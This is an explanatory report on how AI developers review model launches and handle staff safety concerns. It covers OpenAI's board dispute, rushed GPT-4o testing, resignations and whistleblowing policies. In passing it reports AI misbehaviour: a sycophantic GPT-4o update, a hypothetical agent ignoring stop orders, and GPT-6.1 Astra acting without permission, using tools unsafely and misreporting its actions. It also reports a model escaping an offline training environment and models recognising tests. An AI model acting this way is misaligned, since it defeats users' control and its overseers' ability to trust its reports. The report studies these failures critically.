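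The directors also didn't know beforehand about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said she found out from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the directors knowing little about what the company did (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about this (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so readers might discount her testimony on its own. But Toner gave much the same account of the launch.

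Toner also testified about attempts to add an AI safety expert to the board. The directors discussed several researchers, but she said Altman stalled and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds, which contributed to a deadlock. A director with technical knowledge might have asked harder questions about approvals. But an approval may not have meant much in the early days, because Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming only "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

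Sutskever finally took the concerns to the directors in a memo, without going through Altman, the chief executive. He testified that he didn't send it to Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. He sent the memo as a self-deleting email because he feared it would leak. He thought the directors should fire Altman, and they did so in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

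The directors could not make Altman's firing last. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and Sutskever withdrew his support for the firing because he came to believe this too. Campbell thought OpenAI was becoming less committed to safety, but she signed a letter asking for Altman's return because she expected that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted even less. Murati had supplied much of the evidence in the memo, but she also wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and criticised how the directors had handled his removal.

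Altman's general denial is his main answer to all this testimony.

The directors said they received unreliable information about reviews, and they then relied on a memo whose author had not checked important parts of it. Sutskever later said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had learned that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. If directors could have read the safety board's decisions themselves, they would not have needed to rely on Altman's word or Murati's screenshots. They might also have discovered a problem early enough to demand a correction, which is far easier than removing a chief executive.

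### One week to test GPT-4o

By 2024 OpenAI had a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, under which staff were supposed to test a new model for catastrophic risks and give the results to the Safety Advisory Group before launch. OpenAI had also promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of the new process. The Washington Post reported that summer that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date and testers had squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet it, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The Post relied on three people, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." All three spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

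A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously but on the company's behalf, said he had discussed the tight schedule with Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in different cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

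OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said the company had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future. The member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded this was not the best way to do it.

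The review took place, but it was too short for anyone to be confident in it. Nobody in the Post's story said that GPT-4o was dangerous, and staff had expected it to pass. The fallback plan was a real safeguard, because it let executives keep their launch date without launching a model that had failed its tests. But it would have helped only if a week was enough to reveal a problem. The Safety Advisory Group also needed time to question the testers' reading of the results, but had been told not to expect much of it. The launch party was already scheduled, which would have made a borderline result easier to explain away.

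### The sycophantic update that testers doubted

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's process for such updates included automated tests, a trial with a small share of users, and hands-on checks by experienced testers.

OpenAI's automated tests and user trial looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so nobody could measure what these testers had noticed. The people responsible for the launch knew about the doubts and went ahead because users in the trial had liked the model. OpenAI began to withdraw the model three days after releasing it.

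These details come from OpenAI's own account, published in May 2025. OpenAI may have left things out, but it had little reason to invent warnings that it failed to follow. It said it had made the wrong call and would in future let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

The concern got further than most. Someone noticed the problem and told the people who could act, but they gave it less weight than the measurements. Their choice was understandable, because testers often feel something is slightly off, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. But the company could have spent a few days turning the remark into a test, for example by giving the old and new versions the same 200 bad business plans and counting how often each praised them. Ines, the hypothetical researcher with four strange sessions out of 3,000,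 would need her company to do something similar.

### Four ways a review can fail

These episodes involve four kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

| Failure | Episode | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft deployed the model before the safety board had cleared it | Technical controls that keep a model out of live products until reviewers approve it |
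| False assurance | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023; allegedly also the three GPT-4 enhancements | Someone with authority wrongly reported an exemption or an approval | Written decisions that staff and directors can read for themselves |
| Compression | GPT-4o, 2024 | Reviewers had too little time to test the model or question the results | A minimum review period that starts when the final model is ready |
| Overruling | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Decision-makers heard the testers' doubts and launched anyway | Written reasons, and a right for testers to ask for one more test |

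Bypass is probably the easiest of these to detect afterwards. An auditor could compare the company's deployments with the reviewers' approvals and ask about any differences. False assurance takes more work to detect, because the auditor must also find out what people told each other.

Compression and overruling are harder to deal with because the company may have followed every written step. In 2024 an auditor with a checklist could have passed the GPT-4o launch after confirming that OpenAI had tested the model and consulted its advisory group. The auditor would also have needed to ask when the final model had arrived, how many hours the group had spent on the results, and whether anyone had wanted more time.

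Overruling reviewers isn't always a failure, because reviewers can be wrong, and executives who always accepted their advice would be giving them a veto. The 2025 update counts as a failure mainly because the testers turned out to be right. A fairer way to judge executives is to look at every case in which they overruled reviewers, including those that ended well, and see whether their reasons were good at the time.

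### Two decisions to hold back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that in internal safety tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards.

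These faults closely resemble those of Ines's agent and are not among the three dangerous abilities that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its actions. OpenAI therefore had some standard for this behaviour and tests that could show a model falling short of it, which Ines's company lacked. Jain also said that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more willing to go beyond what the user has allowed.

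Internal review clearly contributed to the cancellation, since the evidence came from OpenAI's own safety tests. Whether escalation also contributed is much less clear. OpenAI has not said which body made the decision, whether anyone argued for launching, or whether an employee had to escalate the findings. Executives may have read the results and agreed at once to cancel.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. An agent that ignores instructions is a poor product as well as a risky one, and the company had another model to launch. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 at a fifth of Astra's price, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will act on bad test results when the commercial cost is bearable. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a highly profitable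 model and an ambiguous warning.

Shortly before, on September 20, a different internal OpenAI model got out of a training environment that was supposed to be offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but that they took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied to this run, they missed it by roughly two hours. The company then halted training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

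In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic's safety policy had included a general promise to pause until the company dropped it in February, so the decision looks more like a choice by its leaders than the result of a rule.

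Somebody inside Anthropic must have judged that the filters were not good enough. It may have been an engineer who spent months persuading managers, or an executive who asked for the figures and found them unsatisfactory. Anthropic has not said, so outsiders cannot credit the pause to internal escalation. The difference matters to staff because a company whose leaders happen to be cautious may still be bad at hearing warnings from employees. A pause on general release also doesn't by itself limit how employees use a model internally.

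### The reviews that nobody hears about

Murati's check on the claimed exemption was a success for internal review, but the public might never have heard of it if the directors had not fired Altman. The firing led reporters, and later Musk's lawyers, to ask why he had been removed. If Murati and Altman had got on better, she might never have taken the screenshots. The model would still have gone through the safety board, but nobody outside the company would have known that it had nearly skipped that review.

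Most successes are probably even less visible. For example, a reviewer asks for another week, someone fixes the fault, and the company releases the model without trouble. Nobody leaks this to the press, and the company may not want to publish it because that would mean admitting an earlier version was unsafe. Cancelled launches are an exception when the company had already announced the model, or when the story makes the company look responsible.

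Many failures also stay hidden. If a team skips a review and nothing bad happens, only a few people know. None of the known cases involves a manager reducing a warning to one harmless-sounding line in a weekly summary, as Ines's manager did. This may well be the most common way for a concern to stop before it reaches executives, but executives who never received the warning can't testify about it, and the researcher may assume they read it and disagreed.

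A count of the known episodes is therefore poor evidence that reviews usually fail, or that OpenAI is worse at them than its competitors. OpenAI appears so often partly because a court made its former leaders answer questions. Former leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI have not had to do the same.

Better evidence would require companies to count ordinary cases. Suppose a developer told its directors that it had reviewed 40 deployments in a year, changed seven after review, delayed two, and launched one over a reviewer's written objection. The directors could then read those ten files and a sample of the other 30. If another developer reported 40 reviews with no changes, delays or objections, its teams might be unusually careful, or its reviewers might have stopped reading the submissions. A director could learn a good deal by asking the reviewers what had worried them about five of those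 deployments.

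## Why staff speak up or stay silent

A director who reads the files on past deployments will find only the concerns that somebody raised. If Ines had decided that four odd sessions weren't worth mentioning, the files would contain nothing about them. Researchers have studied how people decide whether to raise a concern for decades, mostly in offices, factories and hospitals and at NASA. None of the studies below took place at an AI developer, so applying their findings to one is an inference.

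### Silence that spreads through an organisation

In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken called it "organisational silence" when employees widely withhold what they know about problems. They saw it more as a collective habit than as individual timidity. Staff watch how managers react to bad news, talk about it with each other, and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

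For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in industries such as consulting and advertising. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. The third most common reason for silence was the belief that speaking up would make no difference, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*. The sample was small, and the 34 include people who had felt this way only once, so the study is better evidence of why people stay silent than of how often they do.

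Both findings plausibly apply to AI labs. A warning about a model is often also a criticism of the people who trained or tested it, and Ines's report implies that her friends' launch tests missed something. The sense of futility may be even stronger than in other industries, such as health care, because a researcher who persuades her company to wait may still expect a rival to release a similar model next month.

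Morrison later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, one survey of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. They found that people who felt they had little power at work were more likely to withhold concerns, according to NYU Stern. An informal, friendly AI lab can still have this problem, since the person who reads the logs may be several levels below anyone who can delay a launch.

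### Why a team with no concerns may be the one to worry about

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take social risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. For *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at one manufacturing company through surveys, interviews and observation. Teams with more psychological safety asked for feedback and discussed errors more, and teams that did so tended to perform better. These results are correlations, and success may also make a team feel safe.

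Amy Edmondson expected better-led hospital nursing units to make fewer drug errors, but in her study of eight units they recorded more, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A director of an AI company should therefore be careful about assuming that a team that reports no safety concerns is the safest one.

Launch dates probably make it socially riskier to speak up. If 20 people have worked towards a date for two months, someone who asks a question in the eighth week can look like the person who ruined the launch, even if the same question would have been welcome in the first. OpenAI's testers didn't need to be threatened to know what result everyone was hoping for, because the GPT-4o launch party was already scheduled.

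### What everyone knows and nobody reports

People may also stay silent because they assume someone else has spoken. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) tested this in three studies. They surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company and found that employees were less willing to speak up about problems they thought several colleagues knew about. The University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019) reports that experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults gave the same result. The experiments make it more likely that shared knowledge causes the silence, although their participants weren't risking a job or a friendship.

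The effect remained after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking and whether they thought it would help. Staff at a lab could therefore feel safe and expect to be heard, yet still not report a fault. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where employees get on well with managers, because each person can easily believe that someone else has passed the problem on. A company where researchers chat with executives every day fits that description.

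Staff may not report a fault because they assume someone else is handling it. For example, a dozen of the 50 engineers trying Ines's agent might see it ignore an order to stop, and joke about it in a chat channel. Each assumes the safety team has noticed. The safety team reads the jokes and assumes the launch team is fixing the fault. A company could reduce this risk with little effort by asking everyone to file a report even if they think it is a duplicate, and by having one named person check that somebody has.

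### How a known fault became acceptable at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which uses official records and interviews to reconstruct the decisions that led to the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had shown damage as early as the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981. Engineers analysed the damage and found reasons to consider it tolerable, and shuttles flew again without disaster. The engineers came to see damage they had once found unexpected as normal, and they judged later damage against that standard. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance".

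The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the seals. Their data were incomplete, NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, but that their sense of acceptable risk had shifted over years. Many people had assumed that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

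Vaughan studied one case, which attracted attention because it ended in disaster. Organisations accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone, so the case shows how people can come to discount a warning, but not how often they are wrong to do so.

This process could be faster in an AI lab, where nobody has a settled idea of how a new model should behave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that models recognising when they were being tested once seemed like science fiction but had become a routine part of the work, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That may be because researchers now understand it or because it no longer surprises them.

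Ines's company might accept four bad sessions in 3,000, then find nine in the next version and call that "broadly in line with previous models". To guard against this, it could write down, before anyone sees the results, what rate would delay a launch. Reviewers should then compare each model with both that rate and the last released model.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff a financial reason to keep quiet. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, describes the agreements the company pressed them to sign. People who signed permanently gave up the right to criticise OpenAI publicly and could not reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

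Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in spring 2024. This put at risk about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million. Until he spoke out, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed such an agreement.

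The news site Vox published the terms that May. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision on taking back equity, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard agreement and released former staff from it, unless the clause was mutual. The threat could still have had an effect without being carried out, because people who signed to protect their shares gave OpenAI no reason to cancel them.

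In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that prevent it, and not punish staff who share confidential information about risks. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda, who still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to give his name. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline.

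Formal restrictions have since loosened at some companies. Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. It began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. AIWI reports that in January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, gave only Anthropic full marks for stating that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored seven out of ten, and Meta and xAI scored zero for disclosing no such protection. These scores measure what companies have published, which may differ from what staff believe would happen to them if they spoke up.

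Staff also face ordinary financial incentives. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI employees work "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could then lose valuable future payouts. Anthropic's stock-market listing made many of its employees millionaires, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*. Wealth could make staff more or less willing to speak up, because those waiting for shares have a reason to keep quiet and those who have already sold enough can afford to resign.

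### Coxon and Robinson leave

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought their safety work was not enough to withstand the pressure of the AI race, though he did not call it fake.

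Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what growing pressure might lead it to do. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he says he was only saying publicly what researchers discuss in private. It adds that Amodei agreed with him more than he disagreed.

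David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. In The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, finding problems and then strengthening safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slower planning, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He also thought that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

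OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He said it was also improving its monitoring and expanding its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which supports his point about holding back models. The cancellation is weaker evidence against Robinson's complaint that the company relies on catching problems late.

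Both men objected mainly to their employers' pace and culture, so their departures are weak evidence that managers suppress particular warnings. Nor do the departures show how common silence is among people who stayed. Researchers could measure that by asking a random sample of staff at each developer whether they had held back a safety concern in the past year. They would need to publish the response rate, since the most frightened employees might be the least likely to answer.

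### Freedom to disagree and power to change a decision

Lab staff do speak out in public. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he also said he thought the risk from present models was low. Alberto's *The Singularity Paradox* lists public statements from three other current employees: Samuel Marks at Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki and Jason Wolfe at OpenAI.

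Few industries have senior staff who give such warnings about their own product, which is evidence against explaining silence by fear alone. But an employee could still find it easier to warn the public about extinction than to tell colleagues that their test is poor and their launch should wait. The public warnings are about the future of the whole industry, and Anthropic's leaders say similar things themselves. Objecting to a colleague's launch means naming people and asking for something by a certain date, and it may involve confidential results.

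Openness at two companies is also weak evidence of openness at the rest. According to Transformer, an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for published whistleblowing policies. Even at OpenAI, staff may have become more cautious after the company dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, whatever its reasons.

People who can speak freely may still have no power over the decision. OpenAI's testers could voice doubts about the 2025 update to GPT-4o, but they lacked the authority that Murati used to send GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board. The research on powerlessness suggests that employees who never see their concerns affect a decision may eventually stop raising them.

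Employees have more power as a group. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that companies listen to criticism partly because they fear that staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and become harder to hire and keep. OpenAI's employees used this leverage in November 2023 to help bring Altman back, but it would be hard to organise staff over a concern as narrow as four sessions in a log.

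### Whether safety-minded staff should stay

Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) is an open letter to AI researchers, published on October 8. Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that a company must build self-improving AI first because its rivals would be worse, since he thinks none of the companies is prepared to build it safely. He also writes from his own experience of motivated reasoning, having once believed what he needed to in order to continue the research he loved.

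Bengio acknowledges that staff inside a lab have far more information and resources than the public. His alternative is work like LawZero's, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. He is therefore also recruiting, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

The case for staying depends largely on who would replace the person leaving. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Their fear of being replaced by someone worse is reasonable, but it can justify staying under almost any conditions, because they can always imagine a worse replacement. Coxon observed a kind of fatalism among colleagues,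 who accepted the AI race and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

Coxon's own case supports both sides. His post drew more than 125 million views, and Hindustan Times reports that within days the leaders of rival labs agreed it was time to slow down. Few resignations have had a similar effect, and Robinson called his own "something of a cliché". By November, Coxon was no longer sure he had been right to leave. He said he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and did not rule out going back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

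Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR because he doubts that governments will restrain AI while outsiders cannot see what AI companies are doing. He gave up an insider's daily knowledge to help build outside checks, which still depend on companies granting access. Wiblin wants staff to object loudly from inside and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. Others are joining AI companies. The researcher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model. He showed his explanation, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), to both employers' communications staff before publishing it, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

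Whether it is better to stay or resign probably depends on the job. When a researcher who makes models more capable resigns, the company loses some speed but little safety. If Ines resigns, perhaps nobody will read the overnight logs, and the record the next review body sees will be missing problems she would have found. But staying helps only if someone acts on what she finds. She could ask herself which decisions she changed in the past year, and write down now what would make her leave, before a few more launches change what she will tolerate.

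## Reporting channels and protection against retaliation

Ines's manager reduced her warning to one harmless-sounding line, and she can't rewrite his summary. A formal reporting channel should give her another way to reach the people who decide. It should also protect her from retaliation, which is dismissal or subtler punishment for raising a concern.

### Taking the four sessions through OpenAI's policy

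OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier developer, and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. A concern about an agent that keeps working after the user tells it to stop would count, even if nobody has broken a rule. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention, so an employee wouldn't have to prove that the fault is common.

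OpenAI wants staff to begin with ordinary discussion, because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. They may use a formal channel at any time, for example if they are uncomfortable raising the concern informally or think it needs more attention. Ines would have good reason to use a formal channel after seeing her manager's summary.

One passage might still discourage Ines. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for someone who has lost an argument, but Ines doesn't know whether the executives heard hers, because they could have had a careful, well-meant debate based on a misleading summary.

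Staff can make a formal report to OpenAI's Compliance team or through the Integrity Line, a hotline run by Compliance that lets them stay anonymous and still exchange messages with whoever handles the report. The team consults experts on the subject, then either concludes that the right people are already dealing with the matter or passes it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation. The purpose is to check whether the right decision-makers have enough information, which is what Ines needs. The process would help less if a researcher's executives had read everything and launched anyway.

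Compliance promises to tell Ines when its review is over, but gives no deadline. For reports of misconduct, OpenAI aims to send an acknowledgment within two business days and an update within 30 days. An intentional breach of its AI safety policies counts as misconduct and can lead to a proper investigation, while Compliance may handle an accidental breach as a safety concern. This gives staff a reason to describe a breach as deliberate, although that accusation is harsher and much harder to support.

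OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including dismissal, demotion, and a pattern of isolating someone because they spoke up. Anyone who retaliates can lose their job. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which many disputes would probably be about. If Ines gets a mediocre review two months after her report, her manager will call it honest feedback, and he may believe it. OpenAI may check on people 30 to 45 days after some kinds of investigations close, but it doesn't list safety investigations among them.

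Staff can also report to a government agency without telling OpenAI first. Going to a journalist is riskier. When it released the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had reviewed the 2024 version and sent its criticisms to OpenAI, which replied that it was already rewriting the policy. In its preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and called the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI still found no way to appeal and no clear separation between Compliance and the company's lawyers and executives. It also couldn't tell whether the promises against retaliation are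 enforceable where the law doesn't already require them. OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down. AIWI was arguably too generous about the two-day and 30-day deadlines, because it didn't mention that they appear only in the rules on misconduct.

### What the other developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that only two of the nine developers it compares, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a dedicated whistleblowing policy as of its June 3, 2026 evidence cutoff.

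| Developer | What outsiders can read | Policy quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google | A code of conduct; the detailed policies are internal | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A policy on misconduct and safety concerns | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy; rules for AI risks were in preparation | 4.7 |
| xAI | A statement that staff can go to government agencies about imminent threats | 1.0 |
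| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics that mentions whistleblowing rules | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that it has a policy | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing | 0.0 |

The differences among the top three mean little. The institute gave OpenAI no points for two-way anonymous communication, although the Integrity Line offers it. It also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI could not find one in the policy.

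Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is narrower than OpenAI's. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not published. Another company runs the anonymous reporting platform, which research partners and outside evaluators can apparently use too. The platform is specifically for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Ines's four sessions, which don't obviously breach it, would fit badly. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other channels, an emergency alert system for harmful uses and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, where Ines could post.

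Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation and covers contractors as well as employees. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google answered that its policies also cover credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. That would be broader than Anthropic's published text, but outsiders, including job candidates, can't check it. xAI, answering the same question, listed only violations of laws and regulations.

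None of the nine developers scored any points for measuring how well its reporting system works. A developer could start by publishing how many safety reports it received in a year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who reported under their own names still worked there 12 months later. The Future of Life Institute notes that Microsoft and Siemens already publish yearly whistleblowing statistics.

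### Four managers and a second route

If a concern has to go through four managers and each passes it on with probability 0.8, it reaches the top with probability 0.8^4, or about 0.41. A company with fairly conscientious managers would therefore still lose most of its warnings.

A second, independent route of the same quality would raise the probability that the concern gets through from 0.41 to 1 − (1 − 0.41)^2, or about 0.65, because the concern is lost only if both routes fail. The company could do equally well with one route if each manager passed on 90% of concerns, since 0.9^4 is about 0.66. A short route is better still. If Ines could write to a board committee through a single intermediary who passes on 80% of concerns, the probability would be 0.8 with that route alone and about 0.88 with the original chain as well.

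Reporting routes are seldom independent in practice. They may share people, as the two formal routes at OpenAI share the Compliance team. If both of the long routes end with the same executive, the probability that a concern gets through falls only from 0.65 to 0.61, provided the executive is as reliable as everyone else. But if the concern is about a launch that the executive badly wants, both routes could fail at once.

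Reporting routes can also fail together even when no manager belongs to both, because a concern that one manager finds awkward will probably seem awkward to the others. If each manager passes on awkward concerns with probability 0.65, one route delivers 18% of them and two routes deliver 33%. Even with two routes, the company would lose two-thirds of the concerns for which it most needed the second.

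These probabilities are invented, and the model overstates how often warnings get through because it ignores how managers change them along the way. Ines's warning would count as delivered even though it was softened. A second route should carry her own words and the four logs. The simplest fix for the first route is to attach the original report to every summary.

### Six people who went public

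AIWI has also published case studies of six named people who raised concerns at technology companies. Only Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement, worked in a frontier developer's core business of building large models. The others are Frances Haugen at Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, and Shane Jones at Microsoft. AIWI found that all six tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed in every case. Jones, for example, warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept it on the market but updated some of its safety features.

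Three of the six founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the same employer. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remained unemployed.

Six successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate of about 60% even in a random sample, and this sample is far from random. AIWI used public sources to choose its six named and 16 anonymous cases from more than 70, and people whose reports achieved nothing are less likely to appear in those sources. It also didn't ask the companies to confirm the accounts. The cases are good evidence that speaking out can work, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often it does.

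The 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. In one of them, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. Companies have legitimate reasons to look for leaks, but the same tool could identify someone who reported a danger. Staff who know about the tool may trust an anonymous hotline less.

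Employees who report internally also risk retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside the company. This is partly because most whistleblowers report internally first, including about three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in the agency's 2021 figures. But 95% is well above 75%, and an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. AIWI sensibly advises seeing an independent lawyer before making a serious report, though Ines might hesitate to hire one over four lines in a log.

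### Who the law protects

California's SB 53 has two levels of protection, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee can report to the authorities a suspected breach of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. "Covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. A court could decide that this group includes anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.

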